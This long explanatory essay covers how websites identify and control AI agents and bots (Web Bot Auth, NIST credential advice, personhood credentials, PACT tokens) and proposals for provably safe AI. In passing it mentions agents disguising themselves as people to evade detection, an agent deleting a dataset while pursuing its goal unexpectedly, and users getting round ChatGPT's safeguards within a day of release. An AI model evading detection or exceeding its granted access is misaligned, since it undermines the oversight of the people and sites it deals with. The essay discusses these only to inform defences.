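The signature may not distinguish one agent from another either. According to Rijo, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service signs all its agents' browser traffic with a single key, although Amazon plans to give customers their own. Until it does, a website that blocks the signature because of one bad customer also blocks all the others. The signature is therefore much less precise than the agent IDs Chan and colleagues propose.

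A signature also does not show what a user has allowed an agent to do. Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should prove they are acting on a user's behalf, within set limits, instead of impersonating the user. Web Bot Auth leaves such proof to other standards. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent fetches a page through a remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

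All such schemes also depend on cryptography. The draft's examples use RSA and Ed25519 keys, which a large enough quantum computer could break, so operators and websites will eventually need signatures designed to resist quantum attacks.

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, chartered a working group in October 2025. The group adopted the protocol on September 1, 2026. The current version expires in March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

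Companies began using signatures before the standard was finished. Cloudflare started accepting them in its programme for verified bots in July 2025 and now checks them across its network. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Visa and Mastercard have worked with Cloudflare on agent payment schemes built on the same foundation. Google is more cautious. Rijo reports that Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the system experimental and advises websites to keep checking internet addresses by default.

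### Why agents are hard to separate from everyone else

Signing works only for agents whose operators choose to sign. A more ambitious proposal is an agent channel, which would carry agents' traffic to a service separately from people's. The channel could be a separate interface, a reserved block of internet addresses or a separate routing system. If a malicious message began spreading from agent to agent, a payment company could close its agent channel while human customers kept paying. Hospitals and payment companies already separate sensitive traffic, and many home routers have a guest network for unfamiliar devices.

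Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a channel might miss many agents or include things that aren't agents. They aren't very worried about the extra traffic, since the channel's rules would apply to it too. The missed agents are a bigger problem, because closing the channel would not stop an attack that spreads through agents using the ordinary website.

Agents can use websites built for people, and websites cannot dependably detect them. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines, are unreliable. Chan and colleagues mention another possible test: whether a visitor acts faster than the average person. Taken literally, that would flag about half of human visitors. A much higher threshold would spare most of them, but an agent could stay below it by pausing between clicks.

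A script that checks train times every morning isn't an agent and has no agent ID, so a website that demanded an ID from every program would block it. If an agent writes such a script and leaves it running, the script's requests are arguably agent traffic, even though no agent is involved when they arrive. A site can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but some operators ignore it, and those operators are unlikely to sign their requests voluntarily.

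Meunier and Major say that websites learn nothing from an unsigned request, not even whether a person or a machine sent it. This is reasonable while few agents sign, but it becomes less true as more do. If a website is visited by 600 people, 300 honest agents and 100 malicious ones, and nobody signs, 10% of the unsigned visitors are malicious. If all the honest agents sign, the figure rises to 14%, although nobody is behaving any worse. The website then has more reason to restrict unsigned visitors, even though 600 of the 700 are people.

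Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, mentions people with disabilities who need an agent's help to navigate websites. Restrictions on agents would be especially hard on them, because an agent channel that leaves out part of a service would give them a worse service.

### Passwords and NIST's advice

People also make it harder to tell agents from humans by giving agents their passwords. In August 2026, *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), noted that businesses may struggle to distinguish a customer from an agent that has the customer's login details. If the agent then makes a bad payment, the bank's records show that the customer made it.

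NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system operating it. The credentials should be short-lived, because people often leave long-lasting keys in configuration files and logs, where others can find and use them. Each agent should also have access only to what its task requires, because an agent with broader access might delete an entire dataset while pursuing its goal in an unexpected way.

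NIST warns that having a person approve each new request for access can backfire. Attackers already exploit people's impatience by sending login prompts repeatedly until the victim approves one. An agent that asks too often could train its user to click "allow" without reading, and the record of approval would then be little evidence that the user had considered the request. The user could instead approve a plan for the whole task in advance.

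NIST has been working on agent identity since February, when it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking how organisations should identify agents and what new standards they might need. It received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In October, NIST followed its August advice with a post on design principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

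This work mostly concerns agents inside organisations, where an employer can issue credentials and require employees to use them. *Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that NIST's project doesn't aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, although later stages might. A hotel website faces this problem when a stranger's agent visits it. NIST recognises that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure option is also easy to use.

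### Who keeps the list of trusted agents

A website can't investigate every travel company that signs a request, so it may rely on somebody else's list, often Cloudflare's. Cloudflare argues for signed agents on the grounds that internet addresses no longer show who is sending a request, and that websites need a better way to admit useful bots while keeping out impostors. Signatures could also help small operators. Meunier and Major note that buying dedicated internet addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, while signing requires only a key pair and somewhere to publish the public key.

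Cloudflare could become a gatekeeper. The protocol doesn't require an agent's operator to know the website in advance, but Rijo reports that Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified. Cloudflare said in 2025 that about a fifth of websites used its network, so an unregistered operator might have trouble reaching a large part of the web, even with valid signatures.

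Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the list. In July 2025, on the same day it added signatures to its verified bots programme, it began testing a service that lets websites charge crawlers for access. Rijo observes that a website can't charge a crawler without knowing which one it is. Cloudflare helps write the protocol, checks the signatures, decides which operators count as verified and sells a service that depends on the result. Publishers may have good reasons to charge, and none of this shows that Cloudflare has treated anyone unfairly.

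One reply is that there can be many lists of signed agents. In October 2025 Cloudflare published a format for these lists that anyone can use. Such a list contains the addresses of key directories, and websites fetch the keys from those directories themselves, so whoever runs the list can't substitute false keys. For instance, a university could publish a list of research crawlers, and a library could choose to trust it.

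That reply answers the objection to the protocol better than the objection to Cloudflare's position. A second registry helps a small operator only if websites consult it, and many website owners will probably keep their provider's default settings. Cloudflare could make the reply much stronger by letting its customers accept other registries as easily as its own.

Having many registries also causes problems. If operators can choose where to register, dishonest ones will look for the registry with the weakest checks, as happened with TRUSTe's seal. Saxe and colleagues also warn that if each vendor builds its own identity system, developers will have to connect to each one separately, and each will have different weaknesses. A shared format would save developers most of that work, but someone would still have to find out which registries do proper checks.

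Websites may also use signatures for purposes unrelated to safety. Flanagan points out that an agent can compare prices and buy something without its user seeing an advertisement, which threatens some companies' business models. A shop that can recognise agents can block those that find its customers a better price as well as those that steal card numbers.

### What an agent reveals about its user

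An agent's requests can reveal more about a person than their browsing does. Someone who visits several airline websites shows an interest in flying. Flanagan imagines a user who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only some of these details, but the agent may pass on more to explain the request or to show that it has permission.

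The risk increases if different services can link their records. An airline might know about the medical condition and a recruitment website about the interview, and an identifier that appears in both records would connect them. Flanagan worries that the information agents exchange to establish trust could allow this linking even when the identifier refers only to the software. Advertisers and data brokers already track people across websites, and agents could tell them explicitly what people want, which they now have to guess.

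Meunier and Major recognise the danger and advise against keys tied to individual people. They recommend keys that represent a company or a role, and they want operators to avoid long-lived identifiers where possible. But one purpose of their protocol is to let a website recognise the same party again, so the directory's address stays the same when the keys change. In their example, Alice's agent signs from an address that contains her name.

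Signing makes privacy harder for people who run their own agents. Someone who uses a large company's agent shares a signature with its other customers, so websites can't identify them by the signature alone. The company, however, may see everything they do. A hobbyist who signs from a personal domain doesn't depend on that company but may be recognisable on every website the agent visits.

Websites could often work with much less information. As Flanagan notes, a service can establish that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave that permission. A hotel needs to know that an agent can pay for the room, and perhaps that a real person is responsible for the booking, but it doesn't need an identifier that the airline also recognises. Web Bot Auth offers no anonymous way to prove such things, so websites that want one will need something else, such as anonymous tokens.

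## Proving that a user is a person, or a trusted one

An agent can try to pass for a person by leaving its requests unsigned, so websites have reason to suspect people too. According to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. Privacy-protecting browsers also hide the technical details that websites once used to tell visitors apart, so stronger privacy protection makes a person look more like a bot. Mozilla says many sites have responded by asking for an email address or a login, or by telling visitors to turn off their VPN (virtual private network), which hides their internet address.

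### One credential per person

A website could instead ask visitors to prove only that they are human. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), a large group that included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oxford, proposed a way to do this in *Personhood credentials*. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, designed not to reveal which person. A body called the issuer decides who receives one.

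The proposal requires issuers to limit each person to one credential, because otherwise a fraudster could collect thousands and assign an AI agent to each. It also requires that uses of the credential be unlinkable, meaning that nobody can trace two uses to the same holder.

The limit applies to each issuer separately, so someone who qualifies with five issuers can hold five credentials and open five accounts on a site that accepts them all. This is tolerable because five fake accounts do far less damage than 5,000, and because the alternative, a single issuer, could shut a person out of much of the internet by rejecting them.

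Tobin South, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the credentials let people prove they are human "without revealing anything else about" their identity. But a credential only proves that a person obtained it. The holder can still lend it to an agent or sell it.

### Signing a token without seeing it

Unlinkability sounds impossible at first. The issuer has to check who someone is and sign their token, yet be unable to recognise that token later. Cryptographers solved this with the blind signature, which takes four steps:

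1. **Blind.** The user's browser picks a random number, m, to serve as the token. It disguises m with a second random number, r, and sends only the disguised version to the issuer.
2. **Sign.** The issuer checks that the user qualifies and signs the disguised number with its private key.
3. **Unblind.** The browser removes r. It now has a valid signature on m, which the issuer has never seen.
4. **Redeem.** Later, the browser gives m and the signature to a website. The website checks the signature with the issuer's public key and records m so that nobody can spend it twice.

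In the version based on RSA, a widely used signature system, the issuer's public key is a pair of numbers, n and e, and its private key is d. "Mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n.

Blind: b = m × rᵉ mod n

Sign: s′ = bᵈ mod n

Unblind: s = s′ ÷ r mod n

Redeem: check that sᵉ mod n = m

A toy example with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7 shows how this works. The browser picks the token m = 5 and r = 2, multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer raises 7 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28. The browser divides 28 by 2 to get 14. The website cubes 14 to get 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the token.

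The issuer's records contain only 7 and 28, while the website has 5 and 14. With realistically large keys, almost any other token could have produced the number the issuer signed, given the right value of r, so comparing the two sets of records reveals nothing. Real systems also sign a scrambled version of m, to stop people from making up a signature and working backwards to a token that fits it.

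Engineers developed the Privacy Pass protocol in 2018 so that users of Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a site, would face fewer of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. A user could solve one puzzle, receive a batch of tokens and use them on later visits. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), its network now handles billions of these tokens a day, mainly for privacy relay services. The tokens' main weakness is that nobody can cancel them individually, so a client that starts misbehaving after using two of its 100 tokens can still use the other 98.

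Anonymous credentials can limit use with a hidden counter. Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025) explains that the holder proves the counter is within the allowed range without revealing its value, and shows a one-time number that prevents reuse. A limit of 1,000 uses an hour would allow one request every 3.6 seconds on average. In some versions, the website can also raise or lower the counter without seeing it.

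Some of these schemes would keep past visits private even from someone with a quantum computer, but that person could forge new credentials. Cloudflare built a quantum-resistant prototype, but a balanced version took 660 milliseconds to produce a 112-kilobyte signature, which is much too slow for a check on every request.

### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare describes a trilemma in controlling access to websites: a system can have any two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability, but not all three. The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a visitor blocked under one account can return under another. Logging in through a company such as Google makes visitors accountable on many independent sites, but it tells that company which sites they use. A system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs someone to set and enforce rules, and Cloudflare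 says no widely deployed system makes the same party both anonymous and accountable.

Cloudflare wants the system to be anonymous, accountable and decentralised all at once. With an anonymous credential, a site can punish bad behaviour by lowering a hidden counter, and the visitor loses access without losing their anonymity. This works only if the visitor can't immediately get a new credential, so somebody has to ration them. The cryptography can make people both anonymous and accountable, but whether the system stays decentralised depends on how many organisations ration credentials and whose credentials websites accept, which the cryptography can't determine.

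### PACT

On June 22, 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and the online shopping company Shopify. TechSpot reported that sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" would issue anonymous tokens. A browser could show the tokens to other sites as proof that a visit came from a person or from an agent acting for one.

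Mozilla's technical account sets a more modest goal. To stop bulk abuse, such as comment spam or mass attempts to log in with stolen passwords, a site only has to verify that each visitor is subject to a limit, not who the visitors are or even whether they are human. The limit has to depend on something that an attacker can't easily acquire in bulk, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an established account.

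Suppose someone who pays for a VPN wants to read a newspaper that usually blocks VPN users. In Mozilla's terms, the VPN company is an Anchor, and it gives the subscriber's browser a small batch of tokens called Endorsements. The newspaper, or a company it hires, acts as the Moderator and keeps a list of Anchors it trusts. The browser exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential by proving that the Endorsement came from an Anchor on the list, without revealing which one. Otherwise, an Endorsement from a clinic's patient website, for example, would reveal that the reader was a patient there.

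The Credential holds a hidden balance. On each visit, the newspaper learns only whether the balance is high enough, and can then raise or lower it. If the reader starts copying the entire archive, the newspaper can refuse to return an updated Credential.

An agent can carry its user's Credentials, in which case the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Alternatively, the agent's operator can run its own Anchor and vouch for its agents. When an agent uses a person's Credential, the site can't tell from the Credential whether the person or the agent is visiting. PACT therefore shows that the visitor has something to lose, much like a deposit, but doesn't prove that a person is present.

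Some people would welcome agents that sites can't tell apart from other customers. The law article *Private Again* (2026) argues that such agents could hide who a buyer is, depriving retailers of the information they need to discriminate. But it also points out that victims of discrimination would lose the evidence they need to prove it.

Two weeks after the announcement, Schlesinger of Google, Jackson of Mozilla and Meunier of Cloudflare turned the design into a draft specification, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026). They want visits to stay unlinkable even if Anchors and Moderators collude, but acknowledge that internet addresses and timing can still link visits. For instance, if a browser obtains a Credential and uses it a moment later, the Moderator can guess that the same visitor did both. A Moderator that trusts only one Anchor also knows which Anchor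 each Endorsement came from.

The draft gives a formula for the damage a malicious user can do. Someone who holds E Endorsements and can make X requests before losing a Credential can make X × E requests in total, so eight Endorsements and 50 requests per Credential allow 400 requests. A Moderator that wants to admit nearly everyone has to trust many Anchors, which also gives attackers more Endorsements to collect.

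Because the Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for a newcomer, it has to give all newcomers the same starting allowance, and Mozilla expects Moderators to set that allowance to suit the weakest Anchor. This gives Moderators a reason to drop weak Anchors, which may well be the ones that serve people without a phone contract or a bank card.

Mozilla wants sites to measure how much abuse comes through each Anchor without identifying anyone. It warns that without enough of this information, sites will probably trust only a few established Anchors, which would become new gatekeepers. The system's openness depends heavily on this feedback, but the July draft's section on it was only a note listing what to discuss.

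PACT was not yet in use at the end of July (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*). In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) was still defining the problem of agents that hide the user by reaching websites through intermediaries.

### Anonymous bots

The same method could cover crawlers and other bots that don't act for a particular person. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes it as an alternative to Web Bot Auth, which ties each request to a named operator. Under the draft, which builds on MoLE, a bot's operator registers with an Anchor, which might check that the company exists or charge it $100. Websites then learn that a bot belongs to an approved group, but not which bot it is.

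A website can limit how many requests each bot makes, but it can't use the credential to single one out. A shop couldn't use it to block a price-comparison agent while admitting other bots from the same Anchor, a kind of selective blocking that signatures make tempting. The tradeoff is that the site can't blocklist or audit individual bots. Rescorla and Barnes note that two bots could pool their allowances if they visit different sites, and that some attacks would be harder to spot. They describe the draft as early and without significant security analysis.

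In this design, bots are also meant to need only a few credentials, which is easiest to arrange if there are only a few Anchors. So the design tends towards concentration as well.

### How much of the web is bots?

On June 3, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had helped make the case for such systems by announcing that bots had overtaken people online. IBM's *The web's top user?* cites data from Cloudflare's tracker showing that bots made 57.6% of requests. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar figure for bots' share of all internet traffic.

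VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* explains that the figure covers only requests for HTML, the files that contain a web page's text and structure. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* notes that Cloudflare's own dashboard still showed traffic as a whole to be about two-thirds human. Similarly, *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026) used Cloudflare data to put the automated share of all web traffic at 30.5% in the first quarter. However, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), published later on Cloudflare's blog, said that more than half of internet traffic was non-human.

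The two measurements can differ greatly and both be correct. For example, a person who opens one news page might request one HTML file and 40 images, scripts and adverts, while a crawler that reads two pages requests only two HTML files. The crawler then makes 67% of the HTML requests but less than 5% of all requests. Neither percentage measures the number of visitors. An IBM researcher observed that a research agent might run 20 searches to answer one person's question.

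What the bots do matters more for PACT than how many there are. Prince attributed the change to agents, but flyingpenguin found that agents were the smallest category in Cloudflare's classification. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Large companies run many of those crawlers and could sign their requests, which would not require ordinary readers to present a token. The best argument for tokens concerns bots that disguise themselves as people. Traffic statistics are a poor guide to those bots, because a well-disguised bot is counted as a person.

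### When an optional token stops being optional

The blog rud.is, whose author does internet-wide measurement, accepts that PACT's cryptography is sound. Its objection is that nobody has settled who may issue tokens, and that the system could close off the web through a "ratchet effect". The argument has three premises:

1. Tokens begin as an optional convenience, and most people come to carry them.
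2. As more people carry tokens, visitors without one look more suspicious, so websites make access harder for them.
3. Each website's choice is reasonable by itself, so nobody ever decides to make tokens compulsory and there is no single decision to reverse.

It follows that people without tokens will eventually be unable to use much of the web.

Widespread adoption is far from certain, since browsers, Anchors and websites would all have to take part. Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022, and Mozilla still discusses a web that depends on them as a possibility. But the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox support PACT. Browsers would collect and use tokens in the background, so if it works as planned, most people will carry them without knowing it.

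The second premise is largely arithmetic, and it works as it does for unsigned requests. Let b be the share of visitors who are malicious, t the share of honest visitors with tokens, and f the share of malicious visitors with tokens. Among visitors without a token,

malicious share = b(1 − f) ÷ [b(1 − f) + (1 − b)(1 − t)]

Suppose 10% of visitors are malicious and none of them can get a token. If half of the honest visitors have tokens, 18% of the visitors without one are malicious. That share rises to 53% when 90% of honest visitors have tokens, and to 92% when 99% do. At that point, a site that blocks everyone without a token will mostly be blocking malicious visitors.

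rud.is also predicts that criminals will farm tokens and sell them. This would actually weaken the ratchet. If half of the malicious visitors had tokens, the 53% would fall to 36%, because a missing token would say less about a visitor. Easily farmed tokens would also be of little use to websites, though, so issuers would try to stop the farming. To limit how many tokens each client gets, they have to count against something stable, and rud.is expects them to end up requiring approved hardware. Google abandoned a proposal of that kind, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. It would have had devices vouch to websites for the software they were running, and critics objected that this would give a few companies a veto over which browsers people could use.

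To prevent the ratchet, rud.is calls for an explicit promise that websites will never penalise visitors without tokens and will only speed up those who have them. That promise would be hard to keep on a busy site, because serving token holders first leaves less capacity for everyone else. Cloudflare gives the example of a server that can handle 100 requests a second but receives 200. If it drops requests at random, each has a 50% chance of getting through. If 90 of them carry tokens and go first, the other 110 are left with ten places, and their chance falls to 9%.

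The claim that nobody decides is the least convincing part of the argument. Cloudflare's default settings alone affect a large part of the web. In July 2025, the company began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains. A default that challenged visitors without tokens could spread the same way, but it would be one company's decision, and people could press the company to reverse it. Browser makers could also refuse to pass on unreasonable demands for proof. The fate of Web Environment Integrity suggests that public objections can work, at least before a system is in use.

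Cloudflare admits that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." It proposes testing whether anyone in the world can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. If approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal, it says, "we should stop". This is a good test for hardware requirements, but it is less clear how it would apply to a web that demanded a phone number from everyone. Cloudflare also doesn't explain who would decide to stop.

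### Who would be left outside

Mozilla says people without tokens would be no worse off than today, because they could still solve a CAPTCHA, create an account or log in through another company. But it also argues for PACT on the grounds that bots now beat people at CAPTCHAs. A site that believes this has little reason to keep accepting CAPTCHAs, so people without tokens would have to create an account or log in through another company, which PACT is supposed to make unnecessary.

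Cloudflare's stronger argument is that websites already block shared internet addresses and demand identification, so the realistic alternative to tokens may be a login page on every site. PACT would clearly improve on that for people with a suitable subscription or account, but it would help others much less.

These proposals would affect each of the groups that rud.is worries about differently. Tor users could benefit, as they did from the original Privacy Pass, if they can obtain Endorsements without giving up their anonymity. The MoLE draft doesn't require special hardware, but people with old devices would need a browser that supports the draft, and the makers of small browsers would have to add that support. Under Rescorla and Barnes's scheme, an archive could register its crawler with an Anchor.

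Tokens might even help people who use assistive tools, because the current alternative is to watch visitors more closely. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore, describes a Cloudflare system that looks for signs of automation throughout a session, including in how visitors move the cursor. In one day it made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones (roughly, domains on Cloudflare's network). Someone who navigates by keyboard or screen reader may hardly move the cursor at all, and could use a token to show they are legitimate without having their movements studied.

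Security researchers who scan the internet have the least to gain. Their scanners don't log in anywhere and have no subscriptions, so no Anchor has a reason to vouch for them. rud.is calls for an exemption for measurement, research, archives and accessibility tools, as well as many independent issuers and a way to appeal for anyone refused a token. The MoLE draft provides for multiple Anchors and strong unlinkability, but not for the exemption or the appeal. Schlesinger and colleagues note that servers can already restrict access however they like.

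### Vetting the users of a powerful model

Rate limits are much less useful to a company that provides a powerful AI model than to a newspaper. A newspaper can tolerate a malicious visitor who makes 50 requests before losing access. But a single answer explaining how to exploit a flaw in a hospital's software may cause serious harm, so the AI company has to decide beforehand whom to trust.

One approach is to give only a selected group access to a model with strong cybersecurity skills. Cloudflare describes Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with AI, as a "controlled research context". It argues that a model's baseline behaviour isn't consistent enough to be a complete safety boundary, and that any model with such skills would need additional safeguards before general release. Checking users is one possible safeguard, and it is an environmental prerequisite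 because the model's safety depends on the right people getting access.

It is hard to tell which users to trust, because a defender and an attacker can both ask a model to find the flaws in the same code. An identity document doesn't show what someone intends, although it helps a company ban them permanently or report them to the police. Proof of a job in security is better evidence of intent, but requiring it favours employees of large firms over students and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software.

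Anonymous credentials could be a partial solution. A professional body, for example, could vouch for a researcher without naming them. But an attacker can split a job into fifty innocent-looking questions, and the company can notice this only if it can link the questions. Rescorla and Barnes accept the same limitation for bots, since abuse controls that depend on identifying the abuser don't work with anonymous authentication. A reasonable compromise would be to give each user a separate pseudonym for each company. The company could then follow one user's questions over time, but it couldn't learn the user's name or match them to an account elsewhere.

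Being refused access to an AI model can also matter more than being turned away by a newspaper, because a reader can usually find the story elsewhere, while only a few companies offer the most capable models. Someone studying their own government's spyware may have good reason to use such a model but also good reason not to send anyone a copy of their passport. A company that requires a passport should at least let people appeal to a human reviewer and accept other evidence that they can be trusted.

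## Proofs of safety that need a mathematical model of the world

Vetting a powerful model's users does not show how the model will behave for the trustworthy ones. Developers mostly rely on tests to find that out, and tests miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that testing can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. It proposes that developers provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, backed where possible by a mathematical proof.

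### A model, a specification and a verifier

The approach has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification within the model and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. In the simplest arrangement, an action the AI proposes goes ahead only if the verifier approves it, so nobody has to understand how the AI came up with it.

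The strongest certificate is a proof that the AI will never break the specification. A weaker one puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation, such as a 1% chance that a machine will overheat. Either certificate applies to the real world only as far as the model describes it accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5. A level 1 model is a trained black box, a level 3 model is one that human experts have fully audited, and a level 4 model comes with a proof that it simplifies the laws of physics without contradicting them. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

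### A robot that must never hit anyone

A hypothetical warehouse robot has one rule: it must never touch a person while it is moving. Because people are hard to predict, the model allows for them moving in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, a very brisk walk. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this technique, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, for modelling people.

The robot is safe if it always has room to stop. The gap it needs is

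gap = vt + v²/2a + u(t + v/a) + e

where v is the robot's speed, t the delay before it brakes, a its deceleration, u the person's top speed and e the error in the measured distance. At 2 m/s, with a half-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², the robot travels 2 metres before stopping, which takes 1.5 seconds. Someone walking straight towards it covers 3 metres in that time. A measuring error of 20 centimetres brings the total to 5.2 metres. The verifier approves a movement only if the robot will still have enough room to stop afterwards. Otherwise the robot brakes.

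The algebra is easy. Most of the work lies in making the assumptions true.

| What the proof assumes | How a warehouse can make it true | What happens on a public street |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows where everyone is, to within 20 cm | Workers wear tags, and managers remove blind corners | A child steps out from behind a parked van |
| Nobody moves faster than 2 m/s | Managers ban running and bicycles | People run, cycle and ride scooters |
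| The floor has enough grip for braking at 2 m/s² | Staff clean up spills | Rain, ice and leaves reduce the grip |
| Only people who know the rules come in | A locked gate keeps visitors out | Anyone can come, including toddlers and dogs |

A spill that cuts the robot's braking to 0.5 m/s² raises the required gap from 5.2 metres to 14.2 metres. A person running at 6 m/s raises it from 5.2 metres to 11.2 metres. The proof would still be correct in both cases, but the robot could hit someone.

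Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this problem. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, that guarantees only about a 6% chance of a safe eight-hour shift. The true chance would be much higher, because most errors don't end in a collision, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after an error. To raise that guarantee to 99%, the chance of error per second would have to be below about 1 in 2.9 million.

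They therefore suggest monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong and handing control to a trustworthy backup if any appear. For example, a robot that detected it was braking more slowly than predicted could slow to a crawl. This helps only if the robot discovers the spill before it encounters a person there.

### The same proof on a public street

On a street, engineers could try to keep the proof valid by making the model's assumptions more cautious. By the same formula, a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² needs a gap of about 25 metres from anyone who might run at 4 m/s. Even at a crawl, it couldn't pass within 2.2 metres of a pedestrian, so it would be very safe but would spend much of its time stationary.

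The engineers could instead add detail to the model, but it is hard to know when to stop. Machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, commenting on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (Manheim, 2024), listed toddlers, deer, kangaroos and future kinds of personal transport as things the model would need to include. He concluded that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require a perfect measure of what the system doesn't know.

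Alternatively, the city could simplify the street until the small model fits, by fencing the pavement and banning crossing. Floridi calls this enveloping, and the burden would fall on pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers have built adequate models by hand where the environment is "known or controllable", as for aircraft controllers, but a city can control a street only by controlling the people on it.

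A third way out is to promise less. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed minimum safety requirements for every self-driving car. Manheim defended these rules as a formal account of how a car can avoid causing accidents. He first wrote that cars following the rules would only *have* accidents if their sensors were wrong, but changed "have" to "cause" after a critic brought up slippery roads and pedestrians. A pedestrian who jumps out from behind a van may still die even if the car meets its specification. Manheim also adopted Dietterich's suggestion to describe such work as provable safety "modulo assumptions".

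### Computers that run only proved code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a much more sweeping change to the surroundings, in which powerful computers would run only programs that come with a proof that they are safe. The proposal relies on proofs being easy to check, even though they can be very hard to find. A checker for one large library of mathematics is only 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and its proof, and people would need to trust only the checker, the specification and the hardware.

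In their example, a terrorist group wants to design and release a virus. The design software would produce a design only with a proof that it was harmless to people. Data centres would not run uncertified AI, DNA synthesisers would not make the virus, and drones would not spread it. Chips could also expire on a set date, work only in certain places, or need a steady supply of digital tokens, which a regulator could withhold to shut the chips down.

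The best argument for this programme is that vetting users doesn't work once anyone can download a model. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a language model Meta had shared with researchers leaked within a week. A company can't block requests to a copy it doesn't control, but the hardware running that copy could.

Their claim that this is the only path to controllable AI is weaker. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This inference holds for a fully described machine with finitely many states, although the proof might be too long for anyone to find. It doesn't hold for the outside world, because nobody has a complete set of axioms for the world, and a safety property may lack a proof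 only because the axioms left something out.

Today, someone who buys a graphics processor can run whatever they like on it. Under the proposal, the law would require all providers of "sufficiently powerful" hardware to block unproved code, and society would agree on the standards. Tegmark and Omohundro don't say how powerful is sufficient. A low threshold would affect students and hobbyists, while a high one might miss people who link many small machines together. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that approved programs will generally not be neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. Developers would therefore have to convert today's AI into ordinary code, though Tegmark and Omohundro hope AI will do most of the converting.

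Tegmark and Omohundro see an advantage in hardware that makes violations physically impossible, because courts are then not needed to deter them. But a researcher whose program is blocked by a chip during an epidemic can't get an exception by explaining why the program is needed, as someone who breaks a badly written law might before a judge. Tegmark and Omohundro do propose formal procedures, such as votes, for changing the rules. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) would extend the approach to money, contracts, voting and government, with secure hardware implementing the new rules.

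They think safety is worth "a fair amount of inconvenience" and possibly trillions of dollars. That would be hard to dispute if the alternative were extinction. The expense and inconvenience would be harder to justify if cheaper measures would remove most of the risk, or if the proofs wouldn't deliver the promised safety.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that proofs would guarantee safety in the physical world, because they apply only to symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in its landing software wouldn't cause a failure. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software,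 so perfect code would still leave about 80% of the risk.

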